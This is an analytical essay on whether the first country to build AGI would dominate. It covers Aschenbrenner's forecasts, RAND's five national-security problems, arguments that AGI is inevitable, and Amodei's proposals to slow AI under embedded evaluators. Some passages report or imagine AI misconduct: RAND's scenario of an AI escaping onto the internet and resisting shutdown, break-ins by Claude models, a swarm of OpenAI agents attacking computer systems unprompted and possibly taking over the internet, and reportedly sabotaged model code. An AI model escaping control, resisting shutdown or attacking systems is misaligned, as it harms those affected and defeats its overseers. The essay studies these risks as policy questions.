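In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese government to make an extraordinary effort once it realised what AGI would mean for national power, though he did not claim that China was already racing. He thought one way it could catch up was by building faster than the United States. In the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total, and he thought power would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. Huawei's best AI chip gave only two to three times less performance for the money than an equivalent from Nvidia, and a determined government could make up the difference by spending more.

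China could also steal what it lacked. Aschenbrenner thought that American algorithms might soon give as much advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but that poor security at the laboratories made them easy to take. A spy could also copy a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and so obtain the model itself. China could then use American automated researchers to start its own intelligence explosion, and might overtake the United States by being less careful.

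Aschenbrenner also considers a large lead necessary for safety. He thinks the leading country might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure it could control its systems. It could do that and stay ahead with a two-year lead, but not with a two-month one. He calls hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful", since either side could break the agreement and reach superintelligence before the other responded. He wants the United States to get ahead and then use its lead to impose safety rules on everyone else.

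This last step also explains how the dominance could last. The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1945, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, which the Soviets first tested in 1949. A temporary lead becomes permanent only if the leader keeps improving faster than everyone else or is willing to hold its rivals back.

### The government project and its timetable

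In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, working with the laboratories much as the Pentagon works with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Under pressure, the laboratories would agree to merge. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site. He called this mainly a prediction, but he also recommended it as the "only sane" option.

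His main reasons for the recommendation were security and control rather than money. He thought no private company could protect its secrets against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. He did not want a chief executive to command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and he trusted the elected government, with its courts and constitutional limits, more than any company's board. He also thought competing companies would find it hard to slow down together at a dangerous moment. Companies could still develop civilian uses later, as they did with nuclear power and jet airliners.

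Aschenbrenner expected the government to act late and then very fast. He pointed to the spring of 2020, when American officials dismissed the danger of Covid-19, then within weeks shut down much of the country, and Congress approved spending worth more than 10% of national income. The Manhattan Project also began slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his work on nuclear reactions, and the full programme started more than two years after Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about the bomb.

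Most of the forecasts below come from that essay. The one about leaks comes from an extract in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

| Date | What Aschenbrenner expected |
|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | AI earns big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving |
| By mid-2026 | Key AGI breakthroughs leak to the Chinese Communist Party |
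| 2026 or 2027 | Officials in Washington become frightened and ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI |
| 2027 or 2028 | AI agents begin to automate software engineering and other office jobs widely, and a government AGI project is under way |
| Early 2030s | The whole American arsenal is probably obsolete |

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, sooner than Aschenbrenner expected the idea to reach Washington. By December 2026 the government had not started one, and the leading laboratories were still competing private companies. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it could still prove correct.

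The forecast about leaks is harder to judge, because successful spying leaves little public evidence. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute accuses Chinese actors of taking American breakthroughs, partly through "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a better one. A developer needs only ordinary user accounts to collect those answers. Distillation can narrow a lead, but it differs from stealing algorithms or weights from inside a laboratory. Mahmood also says that people used to put China about seven months behind the United States. In Aschenbrenner's account, a lead of that size would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast.

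Companies have also raised huge sums without a government project. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of US national income at their peak, which would now be about $100 billion a year. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* compares this with Stargate, a private data-centre venture led by OpenAI, whose backers had committed roughly the same amount. Aschenbrenner's case for a government project, if it is sound, must therefore rest on secrecy, command and safety rather than on the need for money.

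### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation that has long advised the armed forces, published a more cautious analysis in February 2025. On 25 March Mitre presented it to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, called the arrival of AGI "plausible" and its timing "uncertain and hotly debated". He asked the senators to imagine that a company announced a model able to do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. The government should plan for such an event, he argued, because the consequences would be so great. He named five problems:

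1. *Wonder weapons.* AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon. For example, it might find so many weaknesses in an enemy's networks that a single cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to launch one in return.
2. *Systemic shifts in power.* AGI might change what it takes to win a war. If it made hidden forces much easier to find, countries that rely on concealment would lose much of their strength.
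3. *Weapons for non-experts.* AGI might serve as a "malicious mentor" that takes an amateur through the steps of writing destructive malware. Knowing how to make a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as making one, but Mitre warned that other advances are making the practical work easier too.
4. *AI systems with agency.* AGI might act independently of any government. A system that was good at programming could escape onto the internet, pursue goals its designers never intended, and resist attempts to switch it off.
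5. *Instability.* The pursuit of AGI might itself cause a conflict. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to gain a decisive weapon might attack first.

Wonder weapons are a strong reason to reach AGI first, but the other problems are not clearly reasons to race. On systemic shifts, Mitre told the senators that adopting a new technology has historically mattered more than inventing it. An OpenAI paper on international security similarly argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic growth have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. An American AGI could help an amateur attacker or escape its developers' control, just as a Chinese one could. The break-ins by Claude models were far less serious, but they happened at a leading American laboratory. A faster race would also increase the fear that could lead to a pre-emptive attack.

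Mitre's recommendations were correspondingly modest. He wanted national-security officials to understand the technology, which private companies were developing without them. He also wanted the armed forces to experiment with it and look for possible routes to a wonder weapon, and he wanted plans for emergencies, including a loss of control and a surprise Chinese breakthrough. He did not ask the senators for a government project to build AGI.

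### The lost lead and the argument from values

Supporters of the first-mover case often put it more simply than Aschenbrenner did. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement, described in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

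In 2026 Chris Brose, an executive at the defence-technology company Anduril and a former senior Senate aide, argued that the United States could never recover a lost lead in AI. *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, concludes a little less strongly that "falling behind may mean never catching up." It compares the contest to a relay in which every stage uses faster technology, so each American delay puts China further ahead.

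If catching up is difficult but possible, a country that falls behind can spend more, copy the leader or wait for the leader to make a mistake. Losing the lead still does harm, but a government can weigh that harm against others, including the harm from unsafe AI. If catching up is impossible, almost any risk taken to stay ahead looks worthwhile. Brose's claim that it is impossible therefore gives much stronger support to racing, and needs much stronger evidence. Aschenbrenner's own example suggests that followers can recover. He noted that Google looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 and was competing strongly a year and a half later. For Brose to be right, AI would have to begin improving itself so fast that followers could no longer recover in this way.

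The Washington Examiner quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, as saying that whoever combines the best models with the best infrastructure will probably win "the 21st century". He considers computing power the most important input. On this view, which does not depend on AGI, a country could stay ahead by building data centres and restricting its rivals' supply of chips, even if no model ever started an intelligence explosion.

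A Chinese strategist could accept all of these claims and conclude that China must be first, so American supporters add an argument from values. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University, predicts AGI within a decade and urges the "Free World" to win the race while averting the dangers any winner would face.

Aschenbrenner gives the fullest reason for preferring a democratic winner. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order or join a revolt. A dictator with superintelligence could replace them with perfectly obedient robots and use AI to watch every citizen for disloyalty, so the regime might never fall, and its mistakes would never be corrected. Aschenbrenner prefers democracies because they let people disagree, experiment and correct their mistakes, though he doesn't claim to know that American values are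 the right ones.

But obedient robots would weaken the safeguards in a democracy as well. In his essay on the government project, Aschenbrenner counts generals who refuse illegal orders among the checks that make the US government safer to trust than a company. An army of machines that carried out every order would lack that check. Bengio worries about anyone who controls the first superintelligence, and warns that an elected leader could use it to seize power at home. The values argument therefore supports a democratic winner only if that country first sets new limits on its leaders.

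A more immediate version of the argument concerns models already in use. The Center for the National Interest's *The Cost of Second Place in the AI Race* presents the leader as the country that decides who gets access to AI and what its developers build into it. Its examples are political censorship in Chinese models and reported evidence that these models may give certain users deliberately weakened computer code. American companies still use them, sometimes because they cost less. Censorship and sabotage are good reasons for a country to be careful about whose models it relies on, but they are not evidence that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest.

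### What the argument needs to be true

Even people who want the United States to stay strong in AI question how a lead would become dominance. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the country cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities the leader must be ahead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. He is responding to Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, but his questions apply equally to Aschenbrenner's and Brose's arguments.

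For the full argument to succeed, all of the following would have to be true:

- AGI in the strict sense, able to do the work of leading researchers, is close enough that today's decisions will affect who builds it first.
- Automated research makes progress faster and faster, instead of being held back by a shortage of chips, slow experiments or harder problems.
- The leader can stop rivals from stealing or copying its work.
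- The leader can turn better AI into weapons and factories before others catch up.
- The leader's advantage is great enough to overcome nuclear weapons, and a frightened rival does not attack before then.
- Rivals would pursue AGI even if the leader held back, and no workable agreement could stop them.
- The leader can control the AI that it builds, and its government would use the resulting power better than its rivals would.

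The consequences of a mistake depend on which condition fails. If progress does not accelerate, or better AI is slow to change armies and economies, the leader still gains the ordinary benefits of good technology, so the money spent on racing is not all wasted. If rivals would have held back, the race creates the danger it was meant to avert. If the leader cannot control its AI, it gains no advantage from being first.

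## Claims that AGI is inevitable and how they are used in policy

The case for being first assumes that rivals will pursue AGI whatever the leader does. People often express that assumption by calling AGI inevitable, but the word covers four different claims:

- *Technical:* AI companies will reach AGI if they keep training larger models with more computing power.
- *Competitive:* If one company or country does not build AGI, a rival will.
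- *Historical:* Inventions arrive soon after the earlier inventions they depend on, whoever makes them.
- *Political:* Governments and companies could never agree to a halt, or could never enforce one.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. An engineer might be sure that larger models would lead to AGI and still think that governments could ban the data centres that train them. But speakers tend to combine the claims. Amodei makes all four in one paragraph of his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the formula for powerful AI is "incredibly simple", that other companies would build it almost as fast if one held back, that its creation was probably inevitable once humanity had invented the transistor, and that authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones stopped. By "powerful AI" he means something close to AGI in the strict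 sense.

### Scaling and competition

The technical claim rests on scaling laws, which Amodei helped to document. He describes them as the observation that, as developers add computing power and training tasks, AI improves predictably at almost every mental skill that researchers can test. Clark (2025), also a co-founder of Anthropic, recalls in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that the path to transformative AI "was laid out ahead of us".

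A scaling law for a language model usually relates computing power to the model's error in predicting the next word. If every tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by 10%, a thousandfold increase would cut it by about 27%. The law does not specify which tasks a model with a given error could do, so anyone using it to forecast AGI must assume how low the error has to fall. The forecaster must also assume that the pattern will hold beyond the tested range. Amodei wrote in January that this was "not certain", although the trend had lasted for a decade.

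Even a perfect scaling law would describe only what happens if somebody pays for the next increase in scale, not whether anybody will. Anyone who concludes from scaling that AGI will come must also explain why companies or governments will keep paying. The usual explanation is competition.

Allan Dafoe, who directs work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that "military economic competition" forces people to adopt new technologies. He was answering opponents of technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change more than people's choices do. These opponents have argued that a new technology only gives people an option. Dafoe said that many groups may ignore an invention at first, but if one group uses it and gains an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too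 or lose resources to that group.

Competition to build AGI can produce a result that nobody wanted, but it begins with one group's choice and puts pressure on others only if the technology benefits its user. A developer that lost control of its AGI would not gain the advantage that is supposed to make others follow. Competitors can also relieve the pressure by agreeing to binding limits, as rival sports clubs do when they accept a common wage cap. The claim that competition makes AGI inevitable is therefore strongest if AI companies and states could not make a similar agreement.

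### The Mechanize essay

The most sweeping version of the historical claim comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) reject the idea that developers can choose between AI agents that replace workers and tools that only assist them. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no workers. They conclude that, because replacement is so much more useful, people will inevitably create agents that can do every job. Such agents, with robots for the physical work, would amount to AGI in the strict sense.

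They think of technology as a "tech tree", in which each invention makes later ones possible, and say that people discover this tree rather than design it. Their main evidence is that inventors working independently often make the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Whole societies have also converged, as the Aztecs and the Spanish did when they developed separately for more than 10,000 years yet both came to have irrigation, currency, the number zero and professional armies.

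Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that the computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later.

These cases show that a technology rarely depends on one inventor. If Bell had given up, Americans would still have had telephones. The cases do not show what would have happened if Bell, Gray and everyone else who could build a telephone had agreed not to, because nobody wanted such an agreement. The sample also leaves out inventions that people could have made but nobody did, because those leave no rival patent filings.

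Barnett and colleagues consider technologies that governments tried to restrict. They think countries could limit nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity did the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Human cloning looks like an exception, but they answer that it would take decades or centuries to give a country a meaningful advantage. Only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

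Their general rule is that prevention fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". The qualification makes the rule more plausible but harder to test, because its defenders can attribute any case of restraint to advantages that were too small or too slow. Under this rule, AGI is inevitable only if it would bring such advantages, which is disputed. They also concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", and rule out only giving up the technology entirely. This is much weaker than their opening claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now".

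In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Workshop Labs co-founder Drago argues that the order of inventions matters and that people can advance some technologies ahead of others, which is called differential technology development. A society that has a vaccine before somebody engineers the virus is much safer than one that gets the virus first, even if both inventions were inevitable.

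Jan Kulveit objects that the argument treats humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed. He accepts that humanity is "not currently a very coordinated agent" but thinks it is becoming more of one, and that a civilisation that acted intentionally could choose which technologies to develop and in what order. Coordination may not improve in time to affect AGI, but if it does, failures of control in the sixteenth or nineteenth century are a poor guide to what governments can do now.

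### Infeasible and undesirable

Amodei's political claim became narrower during 2026. In January he called the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" untenable, mainly because he saw no "meaningful enforcement mechanism". He argued that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. In September he called for a slowdown, and in November he described only stopping or pausing as "infeasible and undesirable".

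He gave three reasons in November: the world must not let authoritarian states build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. All three are reasons not to want a pause, and none shows that a pause is impossible. The first depends partly on feasibility, because it would disappear if China agreed to stop and inspectors could verify it. The other two would remain, so someone who cares most about curing diseases could oppose even a perfectly enforceable pause. People who want a pause because they think AI is unsafe could also doubt that anyone could arrange one.

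Amodei said that he believes safe AI is possible and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He could hold this position and still think that the world cannot stop, because one company can stop by itself. But the statement shows that his decision to keep building depends on his judgement about safety. If the impossibility of a worldwide halt were enough reason to continue, it would still be enough after he had concluded that AI was unsafe.

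Amodei's explanation of why he changed his mind about slowing AI also addresses whether a slowdown is worthwhile. In September he wrote that proposals to pause or slow AI had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 the models had become a "gold mine of insight". AI was also speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. These developments made extra time more valuable but did not make it easier to verify a promise by China. His plan avoids some of that difficulty because companies in democratic countries could begin to slow down before any global agreement.

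Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, treats the feasibility of an international AI slowdown as something to test. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The United States would give up some of its lead, but even failed talks would provide better evidence of China's intentions than a prediction made before negotiations.

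What is feasible also depends on earlier preparation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei does not even discuss building the capacity to slow AI down later in his January essay. A government with no trained inspectors and no record of where the large data centres are could not enforce a halt this year, but it might be able to in three years if it started preparing now.

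### From prediction to policy

Politicians and company leaders use inevitability to support several policies, and each needs at least one further premise.

#### "We must be first"

Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Superville and Tang reported, sums up this argument. Even if somebody is certain to build AGI, being first may not be worth the risks of hurrying. Supporters of a race must also assume that hurrying would improve their own country's chance of winning, rather than just make every competitor go faster.

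The evidence for the historical claim counts against the idea that the first country to reach AGI would dominate. If inventions tend to appear in several places at once, the first country's lead will usually be short. Neither Germany nor Britain gained lasting dominance from the jet engine. Anyone who believes both that AGI will follow this pattern and that the first country to reach it would dominate must also think that AI would then improve itself so quickly that even a lead of a few weeks would matter.

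#### "Regulation only hands over the lead"

Garekar describes minimal regulation as central to Trump's plan for keeping American dominance. The unstated premise is that regulation would delay American companies by more than their current lead, while delaying rivals less. If the United States were eight months ahead and a new testing requirement delayed its next model by two months, it would still be six months ahead. If the same delay recurred with every generation and China had no comparable delays, the lead would be gone after four generations, so supporters of regulation cannot ignore cumulative delays either. But some rules, such as a duty to report serious incidents, can be met with little delay, and Garekar notes that China is pursuing its own AI governance.

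Regulation can change what companies build as well as how fast they build it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others. He attributes the present direction of AI largely to companies' pursuit of customers and investment.

#### "Prepare rather than prevent"

In January Amodei wrote of making a "battle plan" to defeat the risks of a passage that he said humanity could not avoid. Preparing makes sense if AGI is likely, but choosing preparation over prevention also assumes that prevention has no realistic chance and that working on it would take resources from preparation. The same measure can often serve both purposes. Amodei's September plan would place outside evaluators inside AI companies to help assess whether models are safe. He also calls this the key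 step for verifying that companies keep their promises to slow down. Evaluators with the same access could help verify a pause.

#### "Build it faster"

*The inevitability fetish*, an essay on Substack, separates three beliefs that AI enthusiasts conflate: that people cannot stop AI, that they should not stop it, and that they should make and adopt it as fast as they can. It compares AI with death, which nobody can stop but people still try to postpone. Very few people think that the certainty of death is a reason to bring it on sooner.

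Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation is inevitable, and then that it is desirable because it could bring great wealth, medical cures and longer lives. They end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". *Water Above the Ocean*, whose author claims to be more of a technological determinist than most people, describes their case for a good outcome as "a paragraph and a half of possibilities" without evidence.

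If full automation is inevitable, so are the cures and wealth it would bring, and a company that hurries can only make them arrive sooner. Better evidence of these benefits would not change that. Getting them years earlier could matter a great deal to people who are ill now. But if companies can speed up automation, governments may be able to delay it, and they might use the time to prevent harm.

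### Forecasts by people who can change the outcome

A high probability is not the same as inevitability, and it may conceal how much depends on policy. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by a certain year without an international agreement, and a 30% chance with one. The forecaster also thinks that governments have only a 10% chance of reaching an agreement. The overall probability is then

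0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, or 84%.

On the forecaster's figures, an agreement would cut the chance of AGI by two-thirds. The overall chance is as high as 84% mainly because the forecaster does not expect governments to agree. Someone who saw only the 84% might decide that an agreement was pointless.

The claim that someone will build AGI also leaves open when, by whom and how safely. Even modest rules could shift the date slightly. Lifland estimates that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. On safety, Amodei himself rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. Whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, for example, depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

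Many of the people who predict AGI are also trying to build it, so they can influence whether their predictions come true. When the head of an AI company predicts powerful AI, the prediction is partly a statement of what that company intends to do. It may still be reliable, just as a builder who expects to finish a house by June is often right and usually knows more about it than the neighbours do. But the builder could choose to stop, so the reliability of such a prediction does not show that the outcome is inevitable.

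Companies can avoid this conclusion by pointing to one another. If three companies each continue only because they expect the other two to continue, each forecast is correct and no company can change the outcome alone. They could change it together immediately if each trusted the others to keep an agreement. Amodei calls the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that nobody can slow AI down could also be self-fulfilling, if it leads each company and government to conclude that there is no point in trying.

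### Unstoppable AI and export controls

Some people who say AGI is inevitable also want to keep a rival from getting it. Amodei considers a pause infeasible but wants the United States to keep "holding the line on export controls" against China. If a determined country will get AGI despite export controls, the purpose of the controls is unclear.

The usual answer is that governments can delay a technology even if they cannot prevent it. In his January essay, Amodei argues that democratic countries could slow authoritarian ones for a few years by denying them chips and chip-making equipment, and "spend" that time on building AI more carefully. Barnett and colleagues also accept that delay is possible, but they cite Britain's failed ban on exporting machinery as a warning about how such controls end.

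This answer makes the position consistent, but it also weakens inevitability as an argument against other policies. If delaying AGI by a few years in China is worthwhile, delaying it by a few years everywhere might be too, and inevitability is no objection to either. A government can also enforce limits on domestic companies more easily than on foreign ones. Opponents of a general slowdown therefore need a different argument, such as the fear that China would not slow down in return.

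The export controls are also relevant to the claim that a halt would be unenforceable. To the extent that they work, it is because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips that few companies can make. Inspectors could use the same dependence to check whether a country was keeping an agreement. In a January essay, Amodei wrote that the controls "appear to mostly just work", but he saw no meaningful way to enforce a halt. He could reply that export controls need only slow China for a few years, whereas a halt would have to last much longer, perhaps after China had learned to make the chips itself. That is a reason to doubt that a permanent halt could be enforced, but not necessarily a pause of two or three years.

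If the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, delaying a rival is also hard to distinguish from preventing it from becoming a leading AGI power. A rival that arrived three years late would be permanently behind. Anyone who supports export controls for this reason is claiming that governments can stop one country from reaching AGI in time to compete, even if they cannot stop AGI from being built.

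### Planning without certainty

Some people who speak of AGI as inevitable hold a milder position, that people should plan for it because it is likely and the stakes are high. In January Amodei acknowledged that AI might not advance nearly as fast as he imagined, but he thought people had to "do the best we can to plan anyway".

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe defended a version of this view against critics who say that talk of AGI's arrival deprives citizens of the power to imagine alternatives. He did not want to give people a "naive model of what's possible", because he thinks some social systems resist attempts to change them. He pointed out that Germany and Japan returned to their earlier paths of economic growth within a decade of the Second World War, despite the devastation. He concluded that people who want to shape AI should work where their efforts will have a lasting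 effect and competition will not cancel them out.

Dafoe's advice is sensible if people can tell which efforts are hopeless. Campaigners who wrongly believe they can stop AGI may waste years they could have spent making it safer. Wrongly giving up could be much worse, because they may miss a real chance to prevent a disaster. Even a small chance of success might therefore justify some work on prevention.

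A contrary view holds that nobody knows enough to call AGI inevitable. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in The Dispatch, argues that no one knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible, or whether people could control it or survive its arrival. It still urges policymakers to take precautions against the worst outcomes before it is too late, and it leaves open whether humanity should try to prevent AGI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also lists the article on its website.

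Definitions of AGI differ so much that a claim that it is inevitable has no clear meaning until the speaker chooses a definition. This objection is harder for believers in inevitability to answer than doubt about whether AGI is possible, which has become harder to maintain since December 2025. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain", though success in many domains does not guarantee success in all of them.

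Governments can plan for AGI before these questions are settled. Homeowners buy fire insurance without believing that a fire is inevitable, and they still try to prevent one. A government that thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within ten years would have good reason to prepare for it, but that estimate would not justify ruling out slowing or stopping it.

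## The case for holding a lead while slowing down, or for deterring any winner

People who accept that AI could decide the balance of power can still reject an all-out race to build it. Supporters of pacing want the United States to stay ahead of China but give up part of its lead to work on safety. Supporters of deterrence expect rival states to sabotage any country that tries to win the race, and want governments to use that threat to deter everyone from trying.

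### Amodei's three steps

Amodei dismissed the idea of substantially slowing AI in January 2026 but called for it on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He changed his mind partly because AI was playing a growing role in building its successors, and he feared it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The other reason was an attack that summer by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

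He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading company gives outside specialists, for example from the evaluation group METR, roughly the access that its own employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
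2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that "we will do the same", in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Grech (2026) observed in *Dario Is Right* on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the idea since Trump rejected it.

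*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for the tools needed to pace AI development, but that the industry had not agreed what it would be pacing. Companies could limit the capabilities of their models, the computing power they use, or the share of their resources that goes into developing new systems. Two months later, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) likened pacing to "flattening the curve" of an epidemic, but complained that "no one knows what that means" in practice.

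The second step also faces a legal obstacle, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. Amodei therefore wants a waiver from the US government, but Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that the companies have nobody to ask for one in Europe. Leicht and Singer add that some people think Trump could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

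Much of the plan depends on the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects an evaluator earning a fifth of an employee's pay to apply for a job there eventually. If the company's backers paid the evaluators well, the evaluators would have a reason to please the company. He compares this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

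Amodei had already asked governments to impose the same requirement on other companies, and in November he proposed making it law for all of them. That would give the evaluators legal backing, but legislators would still have to decide who pays them. One possible solution is to follow the main regulator of American national banks, which charges the banks fees and employs the examiners itself.

### Spending the lead

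Amodei says the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian states, chiefly China (quoted and criticised in Shultz 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). He argues that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Those projects might lose control of their AI or, if they kept control, could use it to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

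This rule limits the total delay to the size of the lead. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and cut their speed by half, while China advances at the American companies' original speed. The lead shrinks by one month every two months, so it is gone after sixteen. In that time, the American companies make the progress that would have taken them eight months at full speed, so they gain eight months for safety work. They could slow down more sharply for a shorter period, but the total delay would still be eight months.

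That is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for, so he also wants to lengthen the lead. He would deny China advanced chips and chip-making equipment, crack down on smuggling, and stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. He would also act against unauthorised distillation and improve security at American laboratories. If these measures halved China's speed, American companies could also work at half speed without losing any of their lead.

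The same measures make the third step harder. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation but openly seeks to slow China down and widen the American lead. Leicht and Singer doubt that the rejection is permanent and think Beijing could reconsider if Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

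### From voluntary pledges to law

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with five principles for legislation on the most advanced models:

1. *Risk assessments.* A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents to the public.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models.
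3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every leading company must give them employee-like access.
4. *A speed limit.* A company waits, at first for 60 to 90 days, before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* The government can hold back models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, and that successor builds the next, without people intervening or understanding what is happening. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. He thinks banning all use of AI in AI research would go much too far, because companies have used models for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. The waiting period would allow such work but delay the use of each stronger model.

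Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. He considers even the best practices that Anthropic encourages other companies to copy "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

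Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period and a six-week delay to its next pretraining run, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Lifland estimates that the waiting period, if maintained, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He estimates that the pretraining delay would set it back by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the company's other research would continue. These are middle estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the voluntary measures are useful mainly as practice.

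### Objections to pacing from both sides

Supporters of a race think even a limited slowdown concedes too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it if something goes wrong. Leavy thinks Amodei's safeguards would therefore discourage American companies from releasing such models, although China already leads in them. Users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months.

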